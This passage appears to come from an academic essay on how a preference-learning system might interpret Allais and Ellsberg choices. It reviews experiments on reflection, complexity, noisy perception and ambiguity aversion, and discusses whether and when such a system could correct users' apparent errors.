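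The learner should also look at which choice a person changed, since giving up 2B and giving up 1A imply opposite things about u($5m). A count of how many people became consistent does not show which choice they changed. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not analyse whether revised choices were more or less cautious, because they picked their lotteries to produce violations, not to represent ordinary decisions.

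A learner can learn more from the user's response by first checking that the user has understood. It could include a violation of dominance in the same format and see whether the user corrects it, or ask the user what happens on tickets 12 to 100 in each option. It could also present Allais's reasons next to Savage's, and repeat the question on another day with the options in a different order. If only 20% of people who pass such checks would leave a genuine error uncorrected, a user's refusal to change the choice would raise the probability that it reflects a settled attitude from 50% to 83%. The 20% is a guess, and experiments so far have not measured the real figure.

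## How much people still differ after reflection

Even if a learner could tell considered choices from careless ones, people's considered choices might still differ. After thinking about the Allais problem, one person may accept the independence axiom while another rejects it and keeps 1A and 2B. Two people who accept the axiom may revise different choices, one giving up 2B and the other giving up 1A. People who settle on the same consistent choices may still differ in how cautious they are. Suppose two users both settle on 1B and 2B, but on the scale where $1 million is worth 1, the first values $5 million at 1.2 and the second at 4. If the system offers them a certain $1 million or an even chance of $5 million, the first will take the million and the second will gamble.

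### Whether people accept the axiom

Herweg and colleagues tested 237 people in Bonn, mostly undergraduates. Participants judged four axioms (dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence), made 20 choices between lotteries paying up to €60, and could then revise all of these decisions. Unlike Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants, they could reconsider axioms they had initially rejected. The researchers called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and following it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it.

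By this standard, about 45% of the 237 participants fell into one of three groups. Of these, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% broke axioms only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one intentionally and none by mistake. As shares of all participants, the figures are 11%, 11% and 23%.

The 52% includes everyone who rejected at least one of the four axioms, so it doesn't measure opposition to independence alone. About half of this group had intentionally broken branch independence, and 44% had intentionally broken dominance. Herweg and colleagues did not test the general independence axiom, but branch independence is the one of the four that the Allais pattern breaks. In one of their questions, people chose between a certain €15 and a lottery with a 50% chance of €15, a 30% chance of €24 and a 20% chance of nothing. The matching question replaced a 50% chance of €15 with a 50% chance of nothing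 in both options. At the start, only 40% of people wanted branch independence to choose for them, the lowest figure for any of the four axioms. By the end, 58 people had broken it intentionally and 6 by mistake.

The word "intentional" may be too strong for some of the 58. Someone who broke the axiom and then changed nothing counts as intentional if they had turned it down at the start, even if they were only tired, but as unclassified if they had accepted it. Since most people had turned down branch independence, this rule inflates the intentional count. Among people who had accepted the axiom at the start, the intentional share of clear violations was 62.5% rather than 91%, and was no longer reliably different from half.

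The researchers also chose lotteries in which avoiding regret gives people a reason to break the axioms. The display matched the two options' outcomes number by number, so people could see what they might miss. To test the display's effect, the researchers gave 112 other people the same lotteries without that information. Nobody broke dominance in this format, although 52% had done so in the main experiment. But 86.5% of the clear violations of branch independence were still intentional, so the display explains little of that result.

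Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, reached a conclusion more favourable to expected utility. They asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary investments that would determine how much the students could spend each year in retirement. Two to four weeks later, 237 of them returned for a second session. The students faced the same decisions in seven formats, such as a two-stage lottery and the equivalent one-stage lottery. The researchers split the independence axiom into six simpler axioms. Under each one, a particular change of format should not affect the choice.

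When a student's choices in two formats disagreed, Benjamin and colleagues showed the student both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Returning students revised 46% of these pairs to make them consistent. They changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed, so they were not simply changing whatever they were shown. Inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of the possible number to 11.0% by the end of the first session, rose to 15.1% at the start of the second, and fell to 8.4% by its end. The researchers concluded that most of the violations were mistakes.

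Reflection did not reduce violations of one of the six axioms, which Benjamin and colleagues call the irrelevance of counterfactual choices. Under this axiom, a person's planned investment at age 50 should not depend on whether the plan also included an earlier choice between a safe investment and a risky one. The violation rate was 13.9% before reflection and 14.2% after. Turning down a sure payment might change how people see later risks, much as Allais thought that certainty matters. Benjamin and colleagues tested a model in which turning down a sure payment makes people bolder, but about as many students became more cautious as became bolder.

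The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Herweg and colleagues' 52% is the share of people who rejected at least one axiom, while the 8.4% is the rate of inconsistencies. By the end, 66% of the returning students still broke at least one axiom, although they had up to 19 opportunities. When students left a conflict in place, they said 57% of the time that the situations were different enough to justify it, and 25% of the time that they were indifferent.

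Some people become more consistent even when nobody points out a conflict. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, gave 308 people the same 15 lottery problems five times without feedback. In the last round, 40% made choices that fit expected utility, nearly twice as many as in the first, but 60% still did not. Nobody had criticised the participants' choices, so a wish to please a critical experimenter can't explain the increase.

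### Which choice people change

None of these experiments shows whether people with the Allais pattern tend to give up 1A or 2B. The closest evidence comes from Benjamin and colleagues, whose students moved towards the riskier option, on average, when they revised their answers. The researchers had expected students to change their other answers to match their choices in the simpler formats, but found no sign of this. A designer therefore can't assume that people will keep the answer they gave to the simplest version of a question.

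Students' reasons for revising also complicate the idea that reflection uncovers an existing preference. In 46% of cases they said they had made a mistake, but in 38% they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the axiom. But if the questions did change what someone wanted, other questions might have changed it differently.

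### How cautious people are once they are consistent

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated each group's attitude to risk, using a standard formula in which γ measures risk aversion. Someone with a γ of 0 cares only about average winnings, while someone with a γ of about 1.6 is indifferent between a certain $100,000 a year and an even chance of $150,000 or $72,000. They modeled each answer as the student's own γ plus a random error, and assumed that all departures from expected utility are errors. The variance of the errors fell by about 70% from the start of the first session to the end of the second, but average risk aversion showed no systematic change.

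This is compatible with the drift towards riskier choices. According to the model, most students had a γ low enough that they preferred the gambles, but their errors made them look more cautious than they were. As they made fewer errors, they gambled more. A learner that used their first answers without allowing for error would have overestimated their caution. This result depends on the model being right, and it might not hold for older people, who are usually more cautious than these students were.

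The average was stable, but the estimates imply large differences between students. The typical γ is estimated at about 0.67, with roughly two thirds of the students between 0.08 and 5.3. With every error removed, about a third would still take the certain $100,000 and the rest would gamble. The estimated spread was about the same in both sessions, but its margin of error is large. The model also doesn't allow the spread to change within a session, so it can't show whether reconsidering brought people closer together.

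Similar differences would divide people on the Allais problem. If someone has no other money and γ is below 1, the formula makes $5 million worth 5^(1−γ) times as much as $1 million. When γ is 0.94, this ratio is 1.1, and the two options in each of Allais's choices are equally good. Based on the estimates from the first session, about 57% of the students would have a lower γ and choose 1B and 2B, while about 43% would have a higher one and choose 1A and 2A. These figures are only illustrative, because retirement income is not a lottery prize and other savings would shift the dividing line. But a group could agree completely on expected utility and still split almost evenly on both choices.

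### Coherent extrapolated volition

A designer could aim for what people would want after much more reflection than an experiment allows, and have the system act only where those wishes agree. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this as the goal of a future superintelligent AI acting for all of humanity. A person's volition is roughly what they would want if they were better informed and had thought further. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is for box B. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together.

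LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately, and lists the possibility that human values may not converge as one of its main problems. The original essay does not assume convergence. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where a person's volition is unpredictable, "muddle" for cases where it contradicts itself, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. Coherence is strong agreement between many people's volitions without strong opposition. A strong, clear preference of 10% of people may outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should not guess.

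These terms fit the experiments fairly well. Following dominance looks like a coherent wish at a short distance, since nobody broke the axiom once the display made the dominance obvious. A user who endorses branch independence and keeps breaking it is muddled. The people in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment who changed sides after reading an argument show spread, because what they would want depends on what they happen to read. The students in Benjamin and colleagues' study also showed some spread. Their first choices in the two sessions matched 68% of the time and their reconsidered choices 72% of the time, though most of them faced different amounts of money in the second session. Random choices would have matched 49% of the time.

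A person who understands branch independence and firmly rejects it reduces coherence, even though that person is neither muddled nor unpredictable. In the Bonn results, 58 people rejected the axiom and 6 corrected themselves, so the results don't support the idea that people share a wish to correct the Allais pattern. Yudkowsky thought it should be easier to block coherence than to create it. Even if everyone accepted the axiom, they would not all want the same choice in pair 1 or pair 2. They might still agree that each person's own attitude to risk should govern that person's money.

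The experiments can't refute the proposal, because an hour in a laboratory is very different from years of growing wiser together. Someone who expects values to converge can say that the remaining differences would disappear later. But Yudkowsky gave distant volitions more weight as reasons against acting than as reasons to act, so a prediction of eventual agreement would be a weak reason to override a user today. He set a stricter limit for people helping each other: if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands. He thought an AI would need different precautions, but an adviser that can't reliably predict what someone would conclude after reflection has the same reason for restraint as a friend.

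### One correction for everyone

A learner that made everyone in the Bonn experiment who broke branch independence follow it would have done what 6 people chose for themselves and overruled 58. How much a correction harms users depends on why they broke the axiom and which choice the learner changes. The table shows how two possible corrections would affect users under each of the three readings of the Allais pattern used earlier. It gives each gain or loss as the change in the chance of winning $1 million that would matter equally to the user.

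| Correction | Risk attitude | Distortion | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change 2B to 2A | Loses 3.1 points | Loses 9 points | Gains 0.5 points |
| Change 1A to 1B | Loses 0.5 points | Gains 9 points | Loses 0.5 points |

The user with the risk attitude rejects the axiom and is worse off under both corrections. For this user, 2B is as good as a 14.1% chance of $1 million, because 0.141 squared is 0.02. Savage's correction replaces 2B with an 11% chance of $1 million. Changing 1A to 1B is a much smaller loss for them, but it takes away the certainty they wanted to keep.

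If $1 million matters equally to everyone, Savage's correction would have to help more than 18 users who were rounding to outweigh the loss to one user with the distortion. Averaging the users' utilities doesn't solve the problem, because the average of 1.05 and 2 is 1.525, which favours 1B and 2B for everyone, including the user who was right to choose 1A.

### What a per-person target would have to observe

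To serve each user separately, a learner would first have to find out whether that user accepts the axiom. It should ask even if the user rejected the axiom earlier, and it should require an active answer so that inaction does not count as a considered view. Benjamin and colleagues let people say they were indifferent, unsure or confused, which helps separate these answers from a real rejection.

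The learner would also have to record which choice the user changes, and let them keep both or change both. It would then need to ask more questions about risk, because consistent answers to the Allais problem show only whether u($5m) is above or below 1.1. It should ask some of these on another day, since Benjamin and colleagues' estimates imply a correlation of only about 0.6 between the same person's risk aversion in the two sessions.

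The returning students spent about an hour on each session, and Benjamin and colleagues consider the procedure too long for ordinary financial advice. They suggest shortening it by assuming that people's preferences are transitive, since intransitive choices nearly disappeared after reflection. In Bonn, however, 73% of the clear violations of transitivity were intentional, so this shortcut might overrule some users. No one has yet confirmed that people's reconsidered choices are a better guide to what they want than their first choices. Benjamin and colleagues suggest checking whether people's real investments later move towards the choices they made on reflection, but they lacked the data to do so.

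## Whether risk anomalies come from the difficulty of the task

A learner could correct the Allais pattern with fewer questions if it knew that the pattern came from misjudging lotteries. Some economists think people depart from expected utility largely because lotteries are hard to value, and that researchers have mistaken the resulting errors for attitudes to risk. If they are right, a learner should aim for the choices people would make if valuing a lottery took no effort. We would also expect people to make similar errors about riskless things that are equally hard to value.

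### How noisy perception can produce the Allais pattern

Suppose someone perceives each probability with some error but has a rough idea of which probabilities usually come up. Their best guess then lies between what they see and what they expect. A simple version of this idea uses log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p):

perceived log-odds = λ × true log-odds + (1 − λ) × default log-odds

The default is the probability the person expects before looking, and λ is a shrinkage factor between 0 and 1. If the errors and the usual log-odds both follow bell curves, the guess is most accurate when λ is V / (V + N), where V is the variance of the usual log-odds and N is the variance of the errors. So the noisier someone's perception is, the more they should rely on the default. For example, when N is two thirds of V, λ is 0.6.

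A default of 50% has log-odds of 0, so the second term disappears and the formula raises the odds to the power 0.6. A 1% chance has odds of 1 to 99, which become about 1 to 15.8, so the person treats it as about 6%. They treat 99% as 94%, 10% as 21.1% and 11% as 22.2%. This pattern is probability weighting, although the person is only trying to see the probabilities accurately.

Suppose that u($5m) is 1.2 and that the user applies this shrinkage to cumulative probabilities, which are the chances of winning at least a given prize. Option 1B offers a 99% chance of at least $1 million, which contributes a utility of 1, and a 10% chance of $5 million, which adds another 0.2. Shrinkage changes these probabilities to 0.9403 and 0.2111, so the user values the option at 0.9403 + 0.2111 × 0.2 = 0.9825.

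| Option | Expected utility | Value after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 | 1 |
| 1B | 1.01 | 0.9825 |
| 2A | 0.11 | 0.2219 |
| 2B | 0.12 | 0.2533 |

Expected utility favours the risky option in both pairs, but the user chooses 1A and 2B. Certainty keeps its full value because its log-odds are infinite and do not shrink, while the 1% chance of nothing in 1B looks like 6%.

A learner that undid the shrinkage would recommend 1B and 2B to this user. But the same shrinkage produces the Allais pattern whenever u($5m) is between about 1.05 and 1.28, and expected utility favours 1A and 2A when u($5m) is below 1.1. So even a designer who knew that noisy perception had caused the pattern would need to see the user's other choices to tell whether to correct the choice of 1A or the choice of 2B.

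With a default of 50%, the explanation fails for anyone who values $5 million at 2 or more, because no amount of shrinkage can produce the pattern. The explanation also depends on applying the shrinkage to cumulative probabilities. If the user shrank the probability of each prize separately, they would treat 89% as 78%, value 1B at 1.03 and choose it.

Choices between lotteries can't show whether such weights are an error or deliberate caution, so researchers have looked for the same distortions where caution about risk has no role.

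### Riskless copies of lotteries

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 boxes. In one task, 90 of the boxes held $25 each and the other 10 were empty. The set was either a lottery, which paid the contents of one box opened at random, or what Oprea calls a mirror, which paid the average of all 100 boxes, $22.50, for certain. A cautious person may reasonably value the lottery at less than $22.50, but valuing the mirror at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake.

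In the main experiment, 184 online participants valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors by choosing between each one and a series of guaranteed amounts of money. With lotteries, they treated small chances of winning or losing $25 as if they were larger, and large chances as if they were smaller, as prospect theory predicts. They made almost the same errors with mirrors, so they valued 10% of $25 for sure much like a 10% chance of $25. On average, this pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, was 80% as strong in mirrors.

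People who showed the patterns strongly in lotteries also tended to show them strongly in mirrors (correlation 0.62). Only 14% of people showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors, whereas everyone would if attitudes to risk were the only cause.

The results changed little when Oprea simplified the arithmetic by using 4 boxes instead of 100. He suggests that people were avoiding the effort of setting up the problem properly as well as the arithmetic. Students who played for five times as much money distorted probabilities less, and their distortion was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. He concludes that probability weighting and loss aversion are largely mistakes, and that policymakers should not treat them as part of what people want.

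Oprea did not test the Allais problem, but choices between its mirrors would be easy to judge. The mirror of 1A pays $1 million and the mirror of 1B pays $1.39 million, so anyone who chooses the first loses $390,000 by mistake. But someone who chooses lottery 1A over lottery 1B may want to avoid 1B's 1% chance of winning nothing. Similar behaviour in the two tasks is therefore evidence of a mistake about lotteries only if it has the same cause in both.

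### Confusion or complexity

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu argued in February 2025 that the main cause was confusion about the experiment. Simonsohn wrote on the research-methods blog Data Colada that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. About 21% of all participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance. In earlier experiments, about 3% did.

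Careless answers can look like probability weighting. Suppose a fifth of participants pick a value at random between $0 and $25, and everyone else gives the correct value for each mirror. The average will then be $4.50 for 10% of $25, which is too high, and $20.50 for 90% of $25, which is too low. The medians will still be correct, at $2.50 and $22.50. People who answer carelessly in one task probably do so in the other as well, which would help explain why the errors were correlated.

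Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the result depended on using medians. Even among participants who made no errors on the questions, average values for mirrors differed from the correct values in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between the two tasks was about as strong as before. He also objected to treating the questions as a test, because they were meant to teach participants the payment rules. Participants had to correct each error before continuing, and the error rate on mirrors fell by more than half from the first question to the last.

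Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, replied that the medians for individual tasks were very stable and that the proportion of people showing each pattern led to the same conclusion. For a learner, the proportion of people who make an error is more useful than an average that a few extreme answers can shift. Oprea did show that many careful participants still misjudged mirrors, and that about three quarters of the errors were in the predicted direction. But random errors would also fall mostly in that direction, since most of the scale lies above $2.50 and below $22.50.

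In a revised abstract of their paper, reproduced in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, the critics also attribute the correlation to measurement error. Neither their paper nor a full reply appears to have been published in a journal yet.

Direct choices between two options avoid some of the problem, because random answers pull the results towards an even split instead of the middle of a price scale. The evidence from such choices is mixed. Oprea cites a 2023 experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose almost identically with lotteries and mirrors. According to Data Colada, Wu found large differences. In his experiment, people took more risks with lotteries when a gain was unlikely than when it was likely, but not with mirrors.

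### Whether shared errors would refute prospect theory

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepted that riskless tasks can produce these patterns but rejected the conclusion that complexity should replace probability weighting. Kahneman and Tversky based their theory on general features of perception, such as how people judge brightness and temperature, so they expected similar patterns without risk. They also wrote in 1979 that these departures from expected utility lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". In Wakker's view, finding the same errors in riskless tasks supports their account, and complexity helps explain why the errors occur.

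Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "preference". Oprea uses the word only for a ranking that reflects a person's welfare, while many economists use it for whatever people choose. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denied that his paper rejects prospect theory and said that researchers have long been ambivalent about what the theory describes.

Although the two economists seem to disagree, both think that a system that learns people's preferences in order to serve their interests should not simply adopt the probability weights implied by people's choices. The criticism from Banki and colleagues matters more for such a system, because if people weight probabilities this way only when they face lotteries they understand, the case for removing the weights is weaker.

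### What happens when people understand the task

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed later test in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*. They studied the common ratio effect, using tasks such as a choice between $14 for sure and a 50% chance of $30. In the matching task, both chances of winning were a fifth as large. In the riskless version, all tickets paid the same amount, written as a formula such as 0.5 × $30.

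At first, the results resembled Oprea's. People chose the safe option 17 percentage points more often when it was certain than when both options were uncertain, and the riskless tasks produced a similar gap of 14 points. But among other participants, who had to write down the chance and payment for each colour of ticket just before choosing, the gap remained in the risky tasks and became much smaller in the riskless ones. In a further experiment, a red box reminded people that the riskless tasks involved no risk. Bernheim and colleagues concluded that the riskless pattern arose mainly because people mistook those tasks for lotteries.

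This reverses the argument from mirrors. If people make mistakes in the riskless task because they apply their attitude to risk there, those mistakes don't show that anything is wrong with their choices between lotteries. The researchers found some support for two other explanations with the same implication. People may have used their attitude to risk as a shortcut instead of calculating, or avoided formulas because they doubted their own arithmetic.

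In the risky tasks, the gap was 15 points when people had described both lotteries correctly and 8 points when they had made an error, so misreading the lotteries is unlikely to have caused the common ratio effect here. But people sometimes chose badly even after describing their options correctly. About a quarter of the wrong choices in the riskless tasks came from people who had filled in the tables correctly and only needed to pick the larger of two amounts. Lotteries leave more room for such errors, so the people who fully understood the odds and showed the effect may still have combined those odds badly.

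The effect also does not by itself show a violation of expected utility because, as McGranaghan and colleagues argued, noise can produce it too. People took the safe option about 74% of the time when it was certain and 59% of the time when it was not. By a rough calculation that treats everyone as alike, the noisy-rational model would predict a fall from 74% to about 55%. Bernheim and colleagues say they studied the effect without trying to settle whether it violates expected utility.

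However, this kind of noise cannot explain a majority for both 1A and 2B. A designer who uses the common ratio effect as evidence about the Allais pattern may therefore correct for an error that affects common ratio choices but plays no part in the Allais pattern.

### Asking people how sure they are

If noisy perception distorts choices, people who are less sure of their choices should show more distortion. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber call this doubt cognitive uncertainty, roughly how unsure someone is that they have picked the best option for themselves. Their 2023 work links it to weaker responses when the numbers in a task change. The shrinkage formula predicts this, since noisier perception means a lower λ and so a smaller response to a change in probability.

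A learner could easily ask its user for a confidence rating, but Bernheim and colleagues found that low confidence is a poor sign of error. When people rated their confidence in a risky choice below 50 out of 100, they chose the safe option 43% of the time, and the common ratio effect reversed. When their ratings were higher, they chose the safe option 78% of the time, and the effect was strong. Discarding the unsure choices would therefore make people look more cautious and less consistent with expected utility. The researchers also found that people who were less confident responded more strongly to changes in the numbers in risky choices, but more weakly in riskless ones. They do not rule out that confidence may be related to weaker responses in other experiments.

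The researchers asked 600 other people to rate eight possible reasons for low confidence. For half of the risky choices, the top-rated reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Only 22% of the risky choices had a top-rated reason suggesting that the person might have chosen better, such as not understanding the options or using a poor shortcut. In the riskless tasks, the figure was 52%.

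If our user rates their confidence in 2B at 40 out of 100, they may doubt their reasoning, or they may just know that 2B will pay nothing nine times out of ten. A learner would do better to ask the user whether they understood the odds, whether they found the options almost equally good, and whether they would choose the same way again.

### Thinking one event at a time

Some people may understand each lottery but fail to work out what they would want in the event where their choice matters. Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, tested this with 1,164 students on five problems, including Ellsberg's urn, the Allais problem and a common ratio problem.

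The study's Allais problem used the same probabilities as the tickets described earlier, with imaginary prizes of $100 million and $500 million. In the usual version, people saw the whole problem at once. In the contingent version, they learned what they would receive on the 89 shared tickets and chose which option they wanted if one of the other 11 came up. They decided before the draw, so the actual choice was the same in both versions.

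This separates two requirements of the sure-thing principle. A person must choose in the whole problem as they would if they considered only the event that matters, and their choice in that event must not depend on what the shared tickets pay. Someone who wants certainty for its own sake could still break the principle in the contingent version by taking the safe option only when the shared tickets pay $100 million.

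The contingent version cut violations roughly in half in every problem except the Allais problem, where about as many people became inconsistent as became consistent. One reason may be that the usual version of the Allais problem already listed the payment for each colour of ball, so only 19.1% of people violated the principle to begin with, compared with 57.7% on Ellsberg's urn.

The difficulty seems to be in imagining the event, because violations in the urn problem and an election problem did not fall significantly when Esponda and Vespa only pointed out which event mattered. They conclude that researchers often mistake failures of contingent thinking for unusual preferences. This is reasonable for many people in the common ratio problem, but the Allais results give little reason to expect a user who chose 1A and 2B to become consistent when the question changes.

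A learner could still ask its user the contingent question. It would say that tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million whatever the user chooses, then ask which option they want if one of tickets 1 to 11 is drawn. Later, it would ask again with tickets 12 to 100 paying nothing. Taking $1 million both times would support 1A and 2A, and taking the gamble both times would support 1B and 2B. Different answers would suggest that the shared payment still mattered to the user after the learner had made the relevant event clear. This would be stronger evidence for a risk attitude than the original pattern, though some of it could still be noise.

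### What each cause would license

If the user misunderstood the question or answered carelessly, the learner should discard the answer and ask again in a simpler form. It has no grounds for replacing 2B with 2A, because a meaningless answer doesn't show what the user would have preferred. If the user understood the question but misperceived the probabilities, the learner can estimate the utilities from other choices and then apply the true probabilities. If the user had trouble with contingent thinking, the learner has a reason to favor the answer the user gives to the contingent question, if that answer is stable. If the user understands all this and still wants 1A and 2B, the learner has no evidence of a processing error to correct.

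The hardest case is a shortcut that the user adopts to save effort, as resource-rational models suggest people often do. Oprea allows that a mistake may be someone's best choice once the effort of thinking is counted. Bernheim and colleagues therefore call such choices "improvable" rather than mistaken. A person may be right to use a shortcut even if a better calculator, or someone making the same decision for many people, should not. A user who treats 10% and 11% as equal saves some thought and may lose very little. A machine can compare the two with almost no effort, so it has no reason to copy the shortcut, and the small losses would add up across thousands of users.

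But being able to compute easily helps a machine only if it has the right objectives to work from. Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, perfect calculation and full knowledge of the person's objectives would choose differently. A preference learner does not start with that knowledge. The definition also allows objectives that violate expected utility, so the planner would choose 1A and 2B for someone who values certainty in Allais's way. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever show that someone who understands the options perfectly should have different objectives.

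They also think it is worse to treat a sound choice as improvable than to miss one that could be improved, particularly when someone might use the diagnosis to overrule a person. A learner that followed this advice would need positive evidence of an error before changing a choice of 1A or 2B. Knowing that other people tend to misjudge lotteries would not be enough.

The difficulty of a choice can hide a person's caution as well as create it. Bernheim and colleagues point out that someone who dislikes risk may compare only average winnings when the stakes are small, because working out how they feel about the risk takes more effort. Similarly, a user who picks 1B after a quick calculation of average winnings might prefer 1A after thinking about how it would feel to win nothing. If the user also picks 2B, the two choices satisfy expected utility theory, so a learner that looked for errors only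 in violations of the theory would never ask the user to reconsider.

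## Whether ambiguity aversion is an error of belief or a value

In Ellsberg's urn problem, unlike the Allais problem, a preference learner must infer the user's beliefs as well as their values. If the user has a mistaken belief about the balls in the urn, the learner could correct it in the user's interest. But if the user dislikes unknown odds, they may want the learner to respect that.

### Why no single probability for black fits

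The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Let b be the probability that the user gives to black, so yellow has a probability of 2/3 − b. If winning $100 has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0, the expected utility of each bet is its chance of winning. Choosing red over black means

1/3 > b,

and choosing black or yellow over red or yellow means

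2/3 > 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which simplifies to b > 1/3.

No value of b satisfies both conditions. Changing the utilities doesn't help, because all four bets have the same two prizes.

Random error doesn't explain these choices much better either. In both choices, the expected utility of the bet that includes black exceeds that of the other bet by b − 1/3, so the noisy-rational model predicts that people will take it equally often in each. Nobandegani and colleagues cite an experiment with the same urn but different colour names, in which about 40% took this bet in the first choice and 72% in the second. The model's best fit is about 56% in both, which implies that b is slightly above 1/3. A learner that used this model would advise people to bet on black rather than red, although about 60% of them chose red.

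### Choosing by the worst case

The choices do make sense for someone who considers a range of probabilities and judges each bet by the worst of them. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, gives the standard formula, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989:

value of a bet f = min over p in C of Σ p(s) u(f(s))

Here C is the set of probability distributions the person considers, s is the colour of the ball, and f(s) is what the bet pays for that colour. The person calculates the bet's expected utility under every distribution in C and takes the lowest. For the urn, C might include a distribution for every possible number of black balls from 0 to 60.

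| Bet | Possible chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Someone who follows this rule bets on red, then on black or yellow. The worst case for a bet on black is an urn with no black balls, while the worst case for a bet on red or yellow is an urn with 60. Because the rule uses a different b for each bet, it avoids the contradiction. A much narrower range produces the same choices, as long as it includes numbers of black balls both below and above 30.

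Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, proposed a milder rule that combines the worst case with the person's best guess:

value = ρ × (expected utility on the best guess) + (1 − ρ) × (expected utility in the worst case)

The weight ρ represents the person's confidence in their best guess. If the best guess is 30 black balls and ρ is 1/4, a bet on black is worth as much as a known 8% chance of winning, and a single bet that wins on either red or yellow is worth as much as a known 42% chance. Raising ρ to 3/4 increases these to 25% and 58%. The person still prefers the known odds, but would give up less to get them.

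This rule makes it hard to separate belief from value. In every bet on the urn, a user who considers anything from 0 to 60 black balls possible, with ρ at 1/4, makes the same choices as someone who considers only 7.5 to 52.5 possible and looks only at the worst case. The learner therefore cannot use such bets to work out both how unsure the user is and how much they mind being unsure.

### Four readings of the same bets

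A learner that sees someone bet on red, then on black or yellow, could explain the choices in at least four ways. We can compare these using the earlier example, in which a winning bet on black pays $101 and a winning bet on red pays $100.

The user may be pessimistic, expecting few black balls when considering a bet on black and few yellow balls when considering a bet on yellow. Their beliefs then depend on what they stand to win. The learner should replace them with a single estimate for both bets and, if nothing suggests that one colour is more common, bet on black for the extra dollar. Ellsberg distinguished this pessimism from conservatism, where the person gives the worst case extra weight when choosing but doesn't expect it. To tell which applies, the learner could ask how many black balls the user expects, once with each bet on offer, and rule out pessimism if the answer is 30 both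 times.

The user may instead value known odds. Ellsberg imagines a supporter of Savage objecting that a best guess already accounts for the bad possibilities, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. His conservative chooser replies that the guess is based on very little evidence, and that the rule leads to actions whose expected results don't depend heavily on it. A learner designed around this reply bets on red and estimates how much the user would pay for known odds. If ρ is 3/4 and the user values money in proportion to its amount, a bet on black would have to pay more than $133 for the user to prefer it. Respecting this caution has a drawback outside the laboratory because, as Ellsberg noted, the rule tends to favour familiar actions over new ones, whose odds are less clear.

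A suspicious user may think that whoever filled the urn wants them to lose. If the contents are fixed, suspicion doesn't explain both choices, since the user could still give black a single probability. But if the user thinks the other person can change the contents to suit each bet, choosing red and then black or yellow maximises expected utility, so the learner has nothing to correct except perhaps the suspicion. The learner should find out who filled the urn and what they knew. If the contents were fixed in advance, it can say so and let the user choose which colour to bet on, black or yellow, so that nobody could have filled the urn with that bet in mind.

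Finally, avoiding unknown odds may be a habit. People who sell used cars or offer bets on horses often know more than their customers, and when they do, it is sensible to turn them down. If the user is following this habit, the learner should keep it when dealing with informed sellers and drop it for an urn that nobody has looked into. If the learner treated the habit as a value, it would turn down the extra dollar for no reason, but treating it as an error everywhere could expose the user to better-informed sellers. To test for the habit, the learner could ask the user about two bets that differ only in whether the other side has seen the urn's contents.

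### A bet that unknown odds can only improve

Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, designed a bet that helps test some of these readings. Someone draws a ball from an urn of red and blue balls, puts it back, draws again, and wins $3 if the colours match. If a proportion p of the balls are red, the chance of winning is p² + (1 − p)². This is 50% when the colours are evenly split and higher for any other mix, so an urn with unknown contents can't give worse odds than an even one, however someone has filled it.

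The researchers asked 708 Americans what guaranteed payment they considered as good as each bet. On average, people valued the two-ball bet on the unknown urn at $1.01 and a simple bet on one ball from a 50-50 urn at $1.18, and 55% valued the simple bet more highly. Suspicion about who filled the urn can't justify that preference, and the usual worst-case rule doesn't allow it.

Some of the gap comes from the bet's complexity, because people also valued a two-ball bet on the 50-50 urn less than the simple bet, although both offer a 50% chance. But in a treatment that also included bets mixing the two urns, people still valued two draws from the 50-50 urn more than two draws from the unknown urn.

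Jabarian and Lazarus argue that misunderstanding was not the main cause. They asked 179 of the participants to value urns with 40 to 60, 60 to 100 or 95 to 100 red balls out of 100. The average values were $0.99, $1.32 and $2.08 respectively, so people recognised that more uneven urns were better. Yet these participants avoided the unknown urn as much as everyone else. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone can see that 95 red balls make a match likely without realising that no urn is worse than an even one.

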